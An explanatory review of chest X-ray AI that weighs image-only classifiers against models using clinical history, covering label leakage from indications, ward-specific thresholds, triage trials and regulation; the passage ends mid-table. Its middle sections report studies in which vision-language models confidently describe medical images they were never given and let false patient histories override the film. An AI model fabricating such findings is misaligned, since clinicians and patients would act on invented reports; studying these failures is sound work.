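Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 40% probability of pneumonia in a hospital where 20% of the patients have it. Correcting for the patient's own pre-test probability changes that figure to 12% for a well patient who started at 5%, and to 53% for a feverish patient who started at 30%.

The developer needs a calibrated classifier, the value of π and some way to estimate q, such as the GRACE score. If a patient's history is missing, setting q equal to π gives back the original 40%, so the patient is no worse off than with the image-only classifier. But the formula uses one likelihood ratio for everyone with the same classifier output, and it counts evidence twice if that output and q both reflect the same finding, such as a breathing tube.

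A small network can learn the correction from data. *Fusion of X-Ray Images and Clinical Data* describes an osteoporosis model in which an image network and a clinical network each produce a probability, and a layer of 32 artificial neurons combines the two. Training on patients who have both kinds of data can teach this layer to allow for the overlap between them. But the layer receives only two numbers per patient, so it can't distinguish between the feverish and intubated patients in the earlier example, who have the same pre-test probability, if the image network also gives their films the same probability. The clinical network's inputs also included a chest X-ray diagnosis, so part of its "clinical" information came from someone's reading of a film.

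### Training one network on both

A network can treat the feverish and intubated patients differently only if it receives their clinical details. *Medical transformer for multimodal survival prediction in intensive care* describes one way to supply them. The network divides a chest film into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts the clinical measurements into the same form, and the rest of the network processes both together.

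This design needs training data from many patients with both an X-ray and a clinical record, which rules out ChestX-ray14. According to *Variational Knowledge Distillation for Disease Classification in Chest X-Rays* (2021), models at the time needed the record during testing as well as training. A hospital with incomplete records couldn't have used them for every patient.

In *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs*, Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris (2022) took BERT, a language model trained only on text, and trained it further on films from MIMIC-CXR together with their indications. Its AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.844 for the best model with one type of input and 0.860 for the best earlier model with both. These are micro-averages, which pool the scores for all conditions before ranking them, so a model can raise its AUROC somewhat just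 by giving effusions higher scores than fractures, which are less common.

Khader and colleagues (2023) combined chest X-rays with vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, but left out the indication. This limits what the model can learn about why the doctor ordered the X-ray, but it also prevents the model from using a diagnosis already written in the indication.

### CaMCheX step by step

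*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) combines all of these inputs in one model, CaMCheX. One of its example patients, a woman who had two images taken, has shortness of breath, a temperature of 101.2°F (38.4°C) and a heart rate of 115.

Sloan and colleagues first trained their model on single films, without any clinical data. They trained a ConvNeXt convolutional network on MIMIC-CXR and used it to predict the missing labels in three other datasets. They then trained a new network on the real and predicted labels together, used it to predict the missing labels again, and repeated this for four rounds. Finally, they trained one copy of the resulting network further on frontal films and another on lateral (side) films.

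Each of the patient's images goes through the encoder for its view, which turns the image into a grid of features. The model accepts up to four images, and only 191 of the roughly 228,000 studies in MIMIC-CXR have more.

BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, converts the indication into one list of numbers. The vital signs also go through BioBERT as text ("Temperature: 101.2 Heart rate: 115.0" and so on). This is convenient, but the network has to learn from the characters that 101.2 is a fever and 98.5 is not.

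A fusion transformer then combines everything. A transformer is a network that updates each item in a list by mixing in information from the others, calculating how much to take from each. Tags mark which items are images, which is the indication and which is the set of vital signs. The features of a faint opacity can therefore differ depending on whether the patient's temperature is 101.2 or 98.5. A correction applied to the final score can't change those features. The last layer turns the combined features into 26 probabilities, one per label.

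If a study has no indication or vital signs, the model receives a placeholder. Sloan and colleagues also used placeholders during training, so the network was trained to classify studies with missing items. A placeholder can still provide information about the patient, because the vital signs came from emergency department records and their absence may show that the patient was already on a ward. Comparing complete and incomplete studies would mix this effect with real differences between the patients. A cleaner test would delete the vital signs at random from complete studies and measure how much the scores fall.

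### What each input added

Sloan and colleagues mainly report mean average precision. The calculation for one condition starts by ranking all the films from the highest score to the lowest. At each film that has the condition, it takes the share of films ranked so far that have it, and average precision is the average of these shares. If three of ten films show a fracture and the model ranks them first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. Mean average precision is the average of these values across all conditions.

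A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of films with the condition. A score of 0.3 is therefore poor for a condition that affects a quarter of patients and very good for one that affects 1 in 200. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), the report of a contest on rare chest conditions, prefers this measure because AUROC can look inflated when positive films are scarce. But scores from test sets with different disease rates aren't directly comparable.

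The table shows how CaMCheX performed with different inputs on the contest's 2023 labels.

| Input | Mean average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 0.346 | 0.837 |
| Several views | 0.392 | 0.859 |
| Several views and indication | 0.551 | 0.903 |
| Several views, indication and vital signs | 0.576 | 0.916 |
| Indication alone | 0.268 | 0.745 |
| Vital signs alone | 0.128 | 0.580 |

The extra views added 4.6 points of mean average precision, the indication 15.9 and the vital signs 2.5. Sloan and colleagues compare the final 0.576 with the 0.372 of CheXFusion, the previous leader, and call this a relative improvement of 20.4%, but the gain is 20.4 points, or 55% in relative terms. Their model reached 0.392 from images alone, so only 2 of those points came from reading the films better than CheXFusion, and the other 18.4 came from the indication and vital signs.

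CaMCheX scored an AUROC of 0.934 on the original MIMIC-CXR labels, compared with the 0.806 that Sloan and colleagues list for Jacenków's model. Their figure is lower than the 0.878 above, presumably because they averaged over conditions instead of pooling them. The 12.8-point gap reflects more than better fusion, because CaMCheX also had larger images, side views, vital signs and several more datasets to learn from.

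All of these results come from one Boston hospital, because the contest added its labels to MIMIC-CXR. Testing the model elsewhere is hard when other public test sets lack the indications.

### When the request names the answer

Adding the indication improved CaMCheX far more than any other addition, so it matters how it helped. Sloan and colleagues took the indications from the same radiology reports that supplied the labels. One of their example indications contains "pna" (pneumonia), and another, for a man whose pleural effusions had just been drained, contains "r/o ptx" (rule out pneumothorax).

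The words in an imaging request can be fair evidence, because the doctor's suspicion raises the pre-test probability and a radiologist would have read the same request. But an indication such as "follow-up of pneumothorax" repeats a diagnosis the hospital has already made.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a pneumothorax. The word "pneumothorax" appears in the requests of 70 of them, because an earlier film had already shown it. It also appears in the requests of 30 of the 900 patients without one, because they had a pneumothorax that has since cleared. A program that only searches for the word would have a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 97% and an AUROC of 0.83 without using the images. But it would miss all 30 patients whose pneumothorax nobody had found yet. This is the same problem as with chest drains, except that the clue is in the text.

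The text can also leak the answer more directly. A radiologist who edits the indication while writing the report may add something they saw on the film. If a labelling program searches the whole report, the mention of a disease in the indication can be enough to create a positive label. A developer should therefore use the request as it stood before the film was taken, and take labels from sections other than the indication.

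CaMCheX's results for individual conditions look like what leakage would produce, though they don't prove it. Average precision was 0.90 for infiltration and 0.88 for both pneumonia and pneumothorax, but only 0.65 for lung opacity and 0.50 for consolidation. A model that relied on the film should do better on opacities than on pneumonia. But doctors often write "pneumonia" or "infiltrate" on a request, and seldom "consolidation". Differences in how common the conditions are could explain part of the pattern. CaMCheX's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.945, compared with 0.71 for the image-only network that Andrew Wang, Jiashuo Zhang and Michael Oberst tested on films from the same hospital. Sloan and colleagues don't report the effect of the indication separately for each condition, which would have been the most useful evidence.

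#### Checking for leakage

The easiest check for leakage is to measure how well the text alone predicts each condition. CaMCheX's AUROC of 0.745 from the indication alone is an average over 26 conditions, so the figure for pneumothorax could be very high. A high figure isn't proof of leakage, since symptoms and simple tests, such as those in the GRACE score, can also predict pneumonia well. The developer also has to check whether it comes from symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" or from phrases such as "known ptx" that already state the diagnosis.

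The developer can also test for leakage by removing the diagnosis words from the request, including abbreviations and treatments that give the diagnosis away, such as "chest tube". The developer then retrains the model on the edited text, since a model trained on complete requests might do badly on edited ones just because they look odd. For a fair comparison, the developer removes the same number of other words from a second copy. If the indication's gain of 15.9 points fell to 5 without the diagnosis words, about two thirds of the gain would depend on them. Some of that share would be legitimate evidence of the doctor's suspicion, so two thirds is an upper limit on leakage.

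Swapping indications between patients tests how the model weighs the text against the film. Any model that uses the history will do worse with another patient's, so a lower average score isn't a fault. The test is more informative on films where the answer is clear. If a good upright film clearly shows no pneumothorax, adding "follow-up of pneumothorax" to the request should raise the probability only slightly. A larger rise would be reasonable on a poor film of a patient lying down.

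The developer should also report results separately for patients whose request does and doesn't name the condition, and test on labels that come from the images or from CT. On a smaller test set with manual labels, CaMCheX scored 0.725 and the next-best model scored 0.526. Manual labelling avoids the mistakes of a labelling program, but it removes the overlap with the indication only if the labellers didn't see the report.

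### When the text outweighs the film

A hospital can give a vision-language model the X-ray request without training anything, and the model can still answer from the image if there is no request. The main danger is that, when given a request, the model will answer from it instead of the image.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They used 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, balanced between normal films and films with one of five conditions, and asked the models whether each was normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite answer. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

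| Model | Matching text and image | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A program that ignored the X-ray and got 83% right from the text would get 17% right when the text suggested the opposite answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly that, so the X-rays had almost no influence on their answers.

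GPT-5 had some reason to follow the text, since it was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image. If those errors are independent and equally common on normal and abnormal films, the text-based answer will be right in about 71% of the cases where the two disagree. A model that reads images this poorly and has no reason to suspect a swap should usually believe the text. But some films must have shown an obvious abnormality, and a good reader would have trusted those over the text. A model whose accuracy changes by only one point when it gets the wrong patient's film adds almost nothing to what the doctor already wrote.

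It is also not entirely clear what the text contained, because Restrepo and colleagues describe it in one place as the indication or history and in another as a report of the radiological findings. If it included the findings, the models were given the answer, and the high text-only scores are weak evidence of how they would perform on real requests. Either way, it would still be a problem that the models almost entirely ignored the film.

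In a separate experiment, they added up to five invented reports unrelated to the question, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Smaller models were less able to ignore the reports. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and that of the medical model MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71. The leading models could evidently recognise text about the wrong part of the body, which is much easier than recognising that a plausible history is false.

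#### False histories

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models with plausible but false histories. For each of 240 films, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a believable wrong one. The researchers then rewrote the indication, the earlier report or a draft note to point to the wrong finding, leaving details such as the side and severity unchanged. The models had to choose one of 12 labels, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

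| Text supplied with the film | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 21.2% | 28.3% |
| True indication | 37.1% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| False indication | 27.9% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| True earlier report | 41.2% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| False earlier report | 15.4% | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| True draft note | 70.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| False draft note | 10.8% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

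The draft notes had the largest effect in both directions. The true notes came from the report on the same film, so they contained the answer, and the 70.8% mostly reflects copying from them.

Lee and colleagues also looked only at films that a model had labelled correctly without any text. On average across the ten models, a false indication changed 45.6% of these answers to wrong ones, and a false note changed 78.1%. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer was the false finding about 75% of the time, compared with 18% when the misleading item was an arrow on the film or another patient's earlier film.

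The 45.6% figure needs careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled only about 51 films correctly without text, and the weakest model about 20, so the rates for single models rest on few cases. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses that any change to the input would alter. True histories also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell much less than 45.6% would suggest. With a false indication, GPT-5.5 fell only from about 73 correct films to 67. The models also had no option to reply that the film and the history disagreed, which is what a doctor would most want to know.

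#### Good scores with no image

A vision-language model can also fail when the image itself is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models 200 questions about images that they never supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from an absent medical image, such as a chest X-ray, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose. A hospital could therefore receive a convincing report on an X-ray that failed to upload. The software around the model should check that an image has arrived.

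Four leading models then answered six standard sets of test questions with the images removed. They kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average, and the medical tests were among the worst affected. Guessing accounts for part of the accuracy they kept. One of the medical tests consists of yes/no questions, so a coin toss is right half the time. A model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of that score by tossing a coin.

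Asadi and colleagues also took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest films. On new questions from the same source, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Guessing can't explain that result, so the wording of the questions and options evidently gave away many answers. Even a score above the radiologists' on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model can read a film.

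Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is a weaker check of whether a test depends on images than sending the same questions without comment. GPT-5.1 did worse with the instruction, so the instruction makes a test look more dependent on images than it is.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. On three tests, this left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps questions on which the text leads the model to a wrong answer, so the new scores underestimate how well it interprets images, but they are useful for comparing the models included in the filtering.

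Developers can also change the training to discourage a model from giving the same answer when the image changes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a method that does this by pairing a medical image with a similar-looking one that has a different label. If the model also receives the patient's history, both images in a pair would ideally come with the same text, so that only the film could explain the difference in labels.

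### Systems that ask for the history

The models described so far use only the history they are given. A doctor who sees an unexpected opacity can ask whether the patient has a fever, and some AI systems now work similarly. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests that would best separate them, the third argues against the current favourite, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the whole for consistency. The third role is meant to prevent anchoring, which is sticking to an early idea despite later evidence.

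The researchers turned 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. One begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low oxygen and opacities on imaging. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a fact only in reply to a specific question or test order. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems.

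In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case in visits and tests. With the five roles, it ordered fewer or cheaper tests, which cut the estimate to $2,397, and its accuracy was about the same, at 79.9%. With the roles at a more expensive setting, it reached 85.5%.

Microsoft published newer results in October 2026, with the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right on 80% and physicians on 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could have consulted in a hospital.

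These are strong results for gathering and weighing a history, but they don't measure how well a system reads a chest X-ray. In Nori and colleagues' design, the Gatekeeper's output is text, so a system that orders an X-ray gets a description of the findings and doesn't have to interpret the image, which is the task of an image-only classifier.

A system that asks about the patient's condition could complement an image-only classifier. After the classifier flagged a film, the system could ask the doctor or search the record to find out whether the patient was well, feverish or intubated, then adjust the probability of pneumonia. It would need the classifier's likelihood ratio in each group, and it should word its questions and searches neutrally.

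A model can ask questions and still use the answers badly. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which a model inferred HIV from a patient's use of co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, although both drugs are also standard after chemotherapy or a transplant. The model diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed the more likely diagnosis, a lymphoma that had returned. In another case, a model kept its diagnosis of lung infection through three rounds of new information and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. These two cases don't show how often such errors happen, but MAI-DxO's arguing role is meant to catch errors of this kind.

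According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR X-rays. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

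## Deciding where an image-only model can be used

An image-only classifier can be useful if someone who knows the patient's history acts on its output, or if the history would hardly change the answer. Whether either condition holds depends on how the hospital uses the output. A pneumothorax flag used to move a film up a radiologist's queue needs much less context than one used to decide whether a patient goes home.

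A hospital can work through the choice in six steps.

1. Name the decision that the output will change and the person who makes it. "Read this film next" is specific enough to test, but "support the radiologist" isn't.
2. Ask whether the target is a finding or a diagnosis. If it is a diagnosis such as pneumonia, consider asking the model for consolidation and leaving the diagnosis to a doctor.
3. Decide who will supply the clinical context, and check that this person has it when the output arrives.
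4. Run the model silently on consecutive local films, without showing anyone the results, and count its errors separately for each ward.
5. Set a threshold for each ward, based on the harm of a missed case and the number of alerts that staff can check.
6. Monitor the model after launch, and agree in advance what would make the hospital switch it off.

If nobody can supply the context in step 3, the hospital should limit the model to findings that don't need it, or use a model that receives the history.

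### Pneumothorax alerts for outpatients and in intensive care

Suppose a model detects pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in every ward. (These figures are invented.) About 1% of outpatients and 10% of intensive care patients have a pneumothorax. But 80% of the intensive care cases already have a chest drain, so clinicians would learn nothing new from an alert about them.

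| Per 1,000 films | Outpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Films with a pneumothorax | 10 | 100 |
| True alerts | 9 | 90 |
| False alerts | about 50 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 67% |
| True alerts in patients without a drain | 9 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that are news | 15% | 13% |

In intensive care, only 18 of the model's 135 alerts give the staff new information. This makes its alerts slightly less useful there than in the clinic, even though their positive predictive value is more than four times as high.

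The example assumes that the model finds treated and untreated cases equally well, which is optimistic because some models rely heavily on drains. If it found 78 of the 80 treated cases and 12 of the 20 untreated ones, its sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would miss eight untreated cases and only 9% of its alerts would identify untreated cases.

Finding 12 out of 20 pneumothoraces is realistic for patients X-rayed lying down, as most intensive care patients are. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* reports a sensitivity of 61% for one product on these X-rays, using CT as the reference. The product found 97% of pneumothoraces deeper than 35 mm but only 45% of smaller ones.

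Real software can raise far fewer false alarms among outpatients than the example suggests. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of 93,326 films, mostly from patients of family doctors. Experts reviewed films on which the AI and the radiology report disagreed. They rejected 447 of the AI's pneumothorax findings, about 5 per 1,000 films in the trial, and confirmed 11. The share of pneumothorax alerts that were correct must have been higher than 11 in 458, because the experts didn't review films on which the AI and the report fully agreed.

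#### Using the hospital's records to remove old news

The hospital could suppress alerts for patients whose records already mention a drain. In the intensive care example, this would remove 72 true alerts and leave 18 true and at most 45 false ones, so at least 29% of the remaining alerts would give staff new information. But staff would get no alert if a drain blocked or the other lung collapsed.

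Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested a system with similar exclusions at a group of 12 American hospitals. It was designed to flag only unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, and it excluded small ones and patients with recent chest surgery. The model also received the reason for the examination and an earlier film, so it was not image-only.

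Over 11 weeks, the system screened 97,651 radiographs and flagged 78, about one a day. The radiologist reported a pneumothorax in 56 of these, and the other 22 were false alarms. Thirty of the flags led the radiologist to call the patient's doctors. Huang and colleagues then reviewed the reports and found 33 films that the system should have flagged. It had caught 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

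The system also flagged six films that led to calls but should have been excluded under its own rules, because the patient's location or the report on an earlier film reached the electronic record too late. Step 3 therefore has to check whether the history arrives in time to filter an alert, as well as whether the system can access it.

### Choosing a threshold for each ward

Manufacturers usually supply one threshold per finding. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, applied a pre-commercial model with its default thresholds to a year of upright films from 11,900 inpatient and 3,619 outpatient examinations at a Munich hospital. A radiologist read 200 films from each group to estimate sensitivity.

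| Finding | Alerts per 1,000 inpatient films | Alerts per 1,000 outpatient films | Sensitivity, inpatients | Sensitivity, outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 124 | 46 | 76% | 80% |
| Pleural effusion | 406 | 106 | 76% | 47% |
| Consolidation | 338 | 182 | 59% | 53% |
| Nodule | 387 | 269 | 91% | 81% |

At the same threshold, the model detected 76% of effusions in inpatients but 47% in outpatients, perhaps because outpatients had smaller ones. In the samples the radiologist read, the pneumothorax alerts were correct for 4 of 11 outpatients and 19 of 36 inpatients. These numbers are small, and the outpatient sensitivity of 80% is based on only five cases.

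Changing the threshold helped for some findings but had serious drawbacks for others. A higher threshold for nodules in inpatients cut alerts from 387 to 220 per 1,000 films, and the model still found 10 of the 11 nodules in the sample. For effusions in outpatients, a much lower threshold raised sensitivity from 47% to 87% but also raised alerts from 106 to 440 per 1,000 films.

Rudolph and colleagues chose these thresholds by lowering each one until a further gain of one percentage point in sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of films with an alert. They describe the result as the most sensitive setting that could still be worthwhile.

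The rule allows more extra alerts per extra case detected when the condition is rarer. One percentage point of the alert rate is 100 alerts per 10,000 films. In a ward where 12.5% of patients have a pneumothorax, one percentage point of sensitivity is 12.5 cases per 10,000 films, so the rule allows up to 8 extra alerts per extra case. In a ward where 2.5% have one, a percentage point of sensitivity is only 2.5 cases, so the rule allows up to 40.

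A hospital can make the trade-off explicit by deciding how many false alerts it would accept to avoid one missed case. Call this number k. For a film with probability p of the condition, an alert is worthwhile when the expected harm of missing a case exceeds the expected cost of a false alert:

k × p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the staff would accept 19 false alerts to find one more untreated pneumothorax, the threshold is 1 / 20, or 5%. For a small effusion they might accept only three, which gives 1 / 4, or 25%. The formula requires the model to be well calibrated in that ward, and the harm should refer to cases that nobody has found. If the scores aren't calibrated, the hospital can instead choose a threshold by counting the alerts and new cases at several settings in its silent test.

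Some products don't let the user change the threshold. The hospital should then ask the manufacturer to change it, because a setting outside the instructions may be outside the product's approval.

### Sorting urgent films

Sorting films by urgency is the easiest use to justify for a model without the patient's history. A radiologist who has the request still reads every film, so a missed case waits its normal turn, and a false alert takes some time and slightly delays other patients. The benefit depends on how long films normally wait and whether anyone acts sooner after an early report.

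In Huang and colleagues' test, a flag was available a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. A flag might therefore save a typical patient up to about 24 minutes, but the test didn't measure the actual saving, because nobody saw the flags at the time.

Woznitza and colleagues measured what happened to patients. In five English hospital trusts, they randomly turned AI sorting on or off each day. The AI's findings were available every day, so the experiment tested only the effect of changing the order.

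| Median time from chest X-ray to | Sorting off | Sorting on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. Saving 13 hours makes little difference when patients then wait weeks for a scan. Only 172 patients in the trial had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, as recommended. In an earlier trial, members of the same team had a radiographer report each X-ray immediately and send patients with suspicious results straight to CT. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

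This is strong evidence against buying sorting software to speed up lung cancer diagnosis in a similar system. It has little bearing on pneumothorax, where half an hour can matter and treatment doesn't have to wait for a CT appointment. A hospital should measure the delay it wants to shorten before buying software, since the reporting queue may be only a small part of it.

Published accuracy can also give the wrong idea of how many alerts will be true. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared CXRDetectAI, a triage tool, in July 2026. Its clearance document (FDA, 2026) gives a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.8% for pneumothorax, from a test on 839 films. Of these, 190 showed a pneumothorax, which was at least 3 cm in 167 of them. About 90% of the alerts in this test were true. Among outpatients at 1% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only 24%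 of alerts were true.

Specificity for pneumothorax was 89.7% among films with medical devices in view. In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, that means about 93 false alerts per 1,000 films, compared with 29 at the overall specificity. For pleural effusion, specificity fell from 93.8% overall to 74.8% with devices in view.

### Second reading and nodule detection

A model can also check a radiologist's reading. It can show its marks only after the radiologist has read the X-ray, as a second reader, or during the reading, as a concurrent aid. Second reading takes longer, but it leaves a record of the radiologist's unaided reading, which makes it easier to count the helpful and harmful changes the radiologist makes after seeing the marks.

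Woznitza and colleagues' results suggest how much a second reader could add. Of 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had a film that the AI marked abnormal and the radiologist reported as normal. The median time to diagnosis for these 53 was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose film both called abnormal. Acting on the AI's marks might have helped some of the 53. But "abnormal" meant any abnormality, so the AI may have marked something other than the cancer. The AI's findings were also available in the trial, so a mark on the film was evidently not enough to change the report.

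Checking would take considerable work. The AI and the report disagreed on 28,261 films, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%), which leaves 4,994 with actionable findings. The published summary gives 6,750, but that figure matches the total number of disagreements only if it includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed.

Nodules caused many of the false alarms. On the films with a disagreement, the experts confirmed 1,306 of the AI's nodules and rejected 5,783. Some of the rejected marks may still have been useful, since 150 of the films with rejected nodules (2.6%) came from patients who later had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all films in the trial. The experts judged only what they could see on the film, so a "false positive" here could be a faint cancer or a mark on the film of a patient with cancer elsewhere in the lung.

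A model can detect a nodule from the image alone. Deciding whether to order a CT scan also requires the patient's history, because the risk of cancer depends on their age, smoking and previous cancers, and an old film may show that the nodule hasn't grown. The radiologist should therefore see the earlier films alongside the model's mark.

#### 209 cancers in nearly 500,000 films

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports results from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania that looked for cancer on X-rays doctors had ordered for any reason, including injuries. Software marked possible abnormalities, and radiologists and an outside panel reviewed them before sending patients for further tests.

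| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Films analysed, January 2025 to August 2026 | 494,688 |
| Examinations selected for follow-up | 4,288 |
| Previously undiagnosed cancers | 209 |

The programme found one new cancer for every 2,367 films and every 21 examinations selected for follow-up. Of 189 patients with enough data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, which put them outside the age limits of the Czech screening programme. Reaching such patients is an advantage of using films that hospitals take anyway.

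The other 4,079 selected examinations don't measure the software's false alarms, because people had already removed many of its marks by that stage and some patients had known cancers. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the 209 cancers might have been found just as quickly without the software. About 44% of the newly diagnosed lung cancers were at stages I to III, compared with 29% of the previously known or treated ones. That difference can't show earlier detection, because the two groups of patients aren't comparable. The presenter was the chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague company that makes chest X-ray software.

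### Reporting normal films without a radiologist

Most of the work that software could save is on normal films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites studies in which between 1% and 20% of chest films showed disease. If a model reported the most clearly normal films by itself, radiologists could spend their time on the rest. But nobody who knows the patient's history would look at the films the model reported, so this use needs much stronger evidence than sorting does.

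Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 99% for any important abnormality and is confident enough to report 30% of the normal films. (These figures are also invented.)

| Per 10,000 films | 1% abnormal | 20% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films that the model reports | 2,970 | 2,400 |
| Abnormal films that it reports as normal | 1 | 20 |
| Share of its reports that are wrong | 0.03% | 0.8% |

In the second setting, the model saves less work and makes 20 times as many mistakes. Its negative predictive value (the share of its "normal" results that are correct) still looks excellent in both settings, at over 99%.

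A model can have a high negative predictive value mainly because the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department sample in which AI had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a pneumothorax, and the AI missed one of them. A program that always answered "no" would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8% in the same sample.

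In the British trial, the AI classified the film as normal and the radiologist called it abnormal for 22 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. If the AI had reported the films it classified as normal without a radiologist, those patients could have left with a normal report. The hospitals weren't using the software this way, and a more cautious threshold would probably have caught some of the 22.

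Missing clinical context is a further problem, and a better threshold can't solve it. A patient with a weakened immune system can have pneumonia and a normal film. The report "no visible abnormality" would be correct, but a doctor might take it to mean that the patient has no infection. A hospital could use the request to keep patients with weakened immune systems out of the automatic stream, along with anyone who has had cancer or a recent chest operation. It would also need a rule for films that arrive without a request, and the safest is to send them to a radiologist.

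### Where no radiologist is available

In some clinics, a family doctor or nurse has to act on the film before any radiologist can see it. The alternative to the model is then a less experienced reader, so a model can be worth using even if it is worse than a radiologist. That reader usually knows the patient's symptoms, which helps, but may not be able to tell when the model has misread the film.

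Tuberculosis screening is the best-established use for image-only models. Since 2021, a conditional World Health Organization recommendation has allowed programmes to replace human readers with software when screening people aged 15 or over. This works because anyone with a positive X-ray then has a sputum test, which can confirm or reject the finding.

*International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports that only 8.3% of its software's tuberculosis alerts were correct, because the disease was rare among the patients. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would give the same figure at 1% prevalence. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 9 of the 10 with tuberculosis and 99 without it. That may be acceptable if the 108 people flagged are sent for a sputum test, but not if they are started on months of treatment.

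Without a radiologist, the model's output should lead to a further test or a referral whose burden is small compared with the harm of a missed case. An image-only model should not be used to choose between antibiotics for pneumonia and diuretics for heart failure when the clinic can't confirm either diagnosis. For a suspected tension pneumothorax, waiting for any film or software result could be dangerous, so the doctor has to act on the patient's condition.

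### What regulators allow

In the United States, most of these products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, for the use stated in the application. The clearance therefore depends on what the user does with the output. These four examples all cover findings on adult films:

| Product | FDA clearance | Cleared use |
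|---|---|---|
| qXR-LN | 2023 | Second reader for nodules of 6 to 30 mm |
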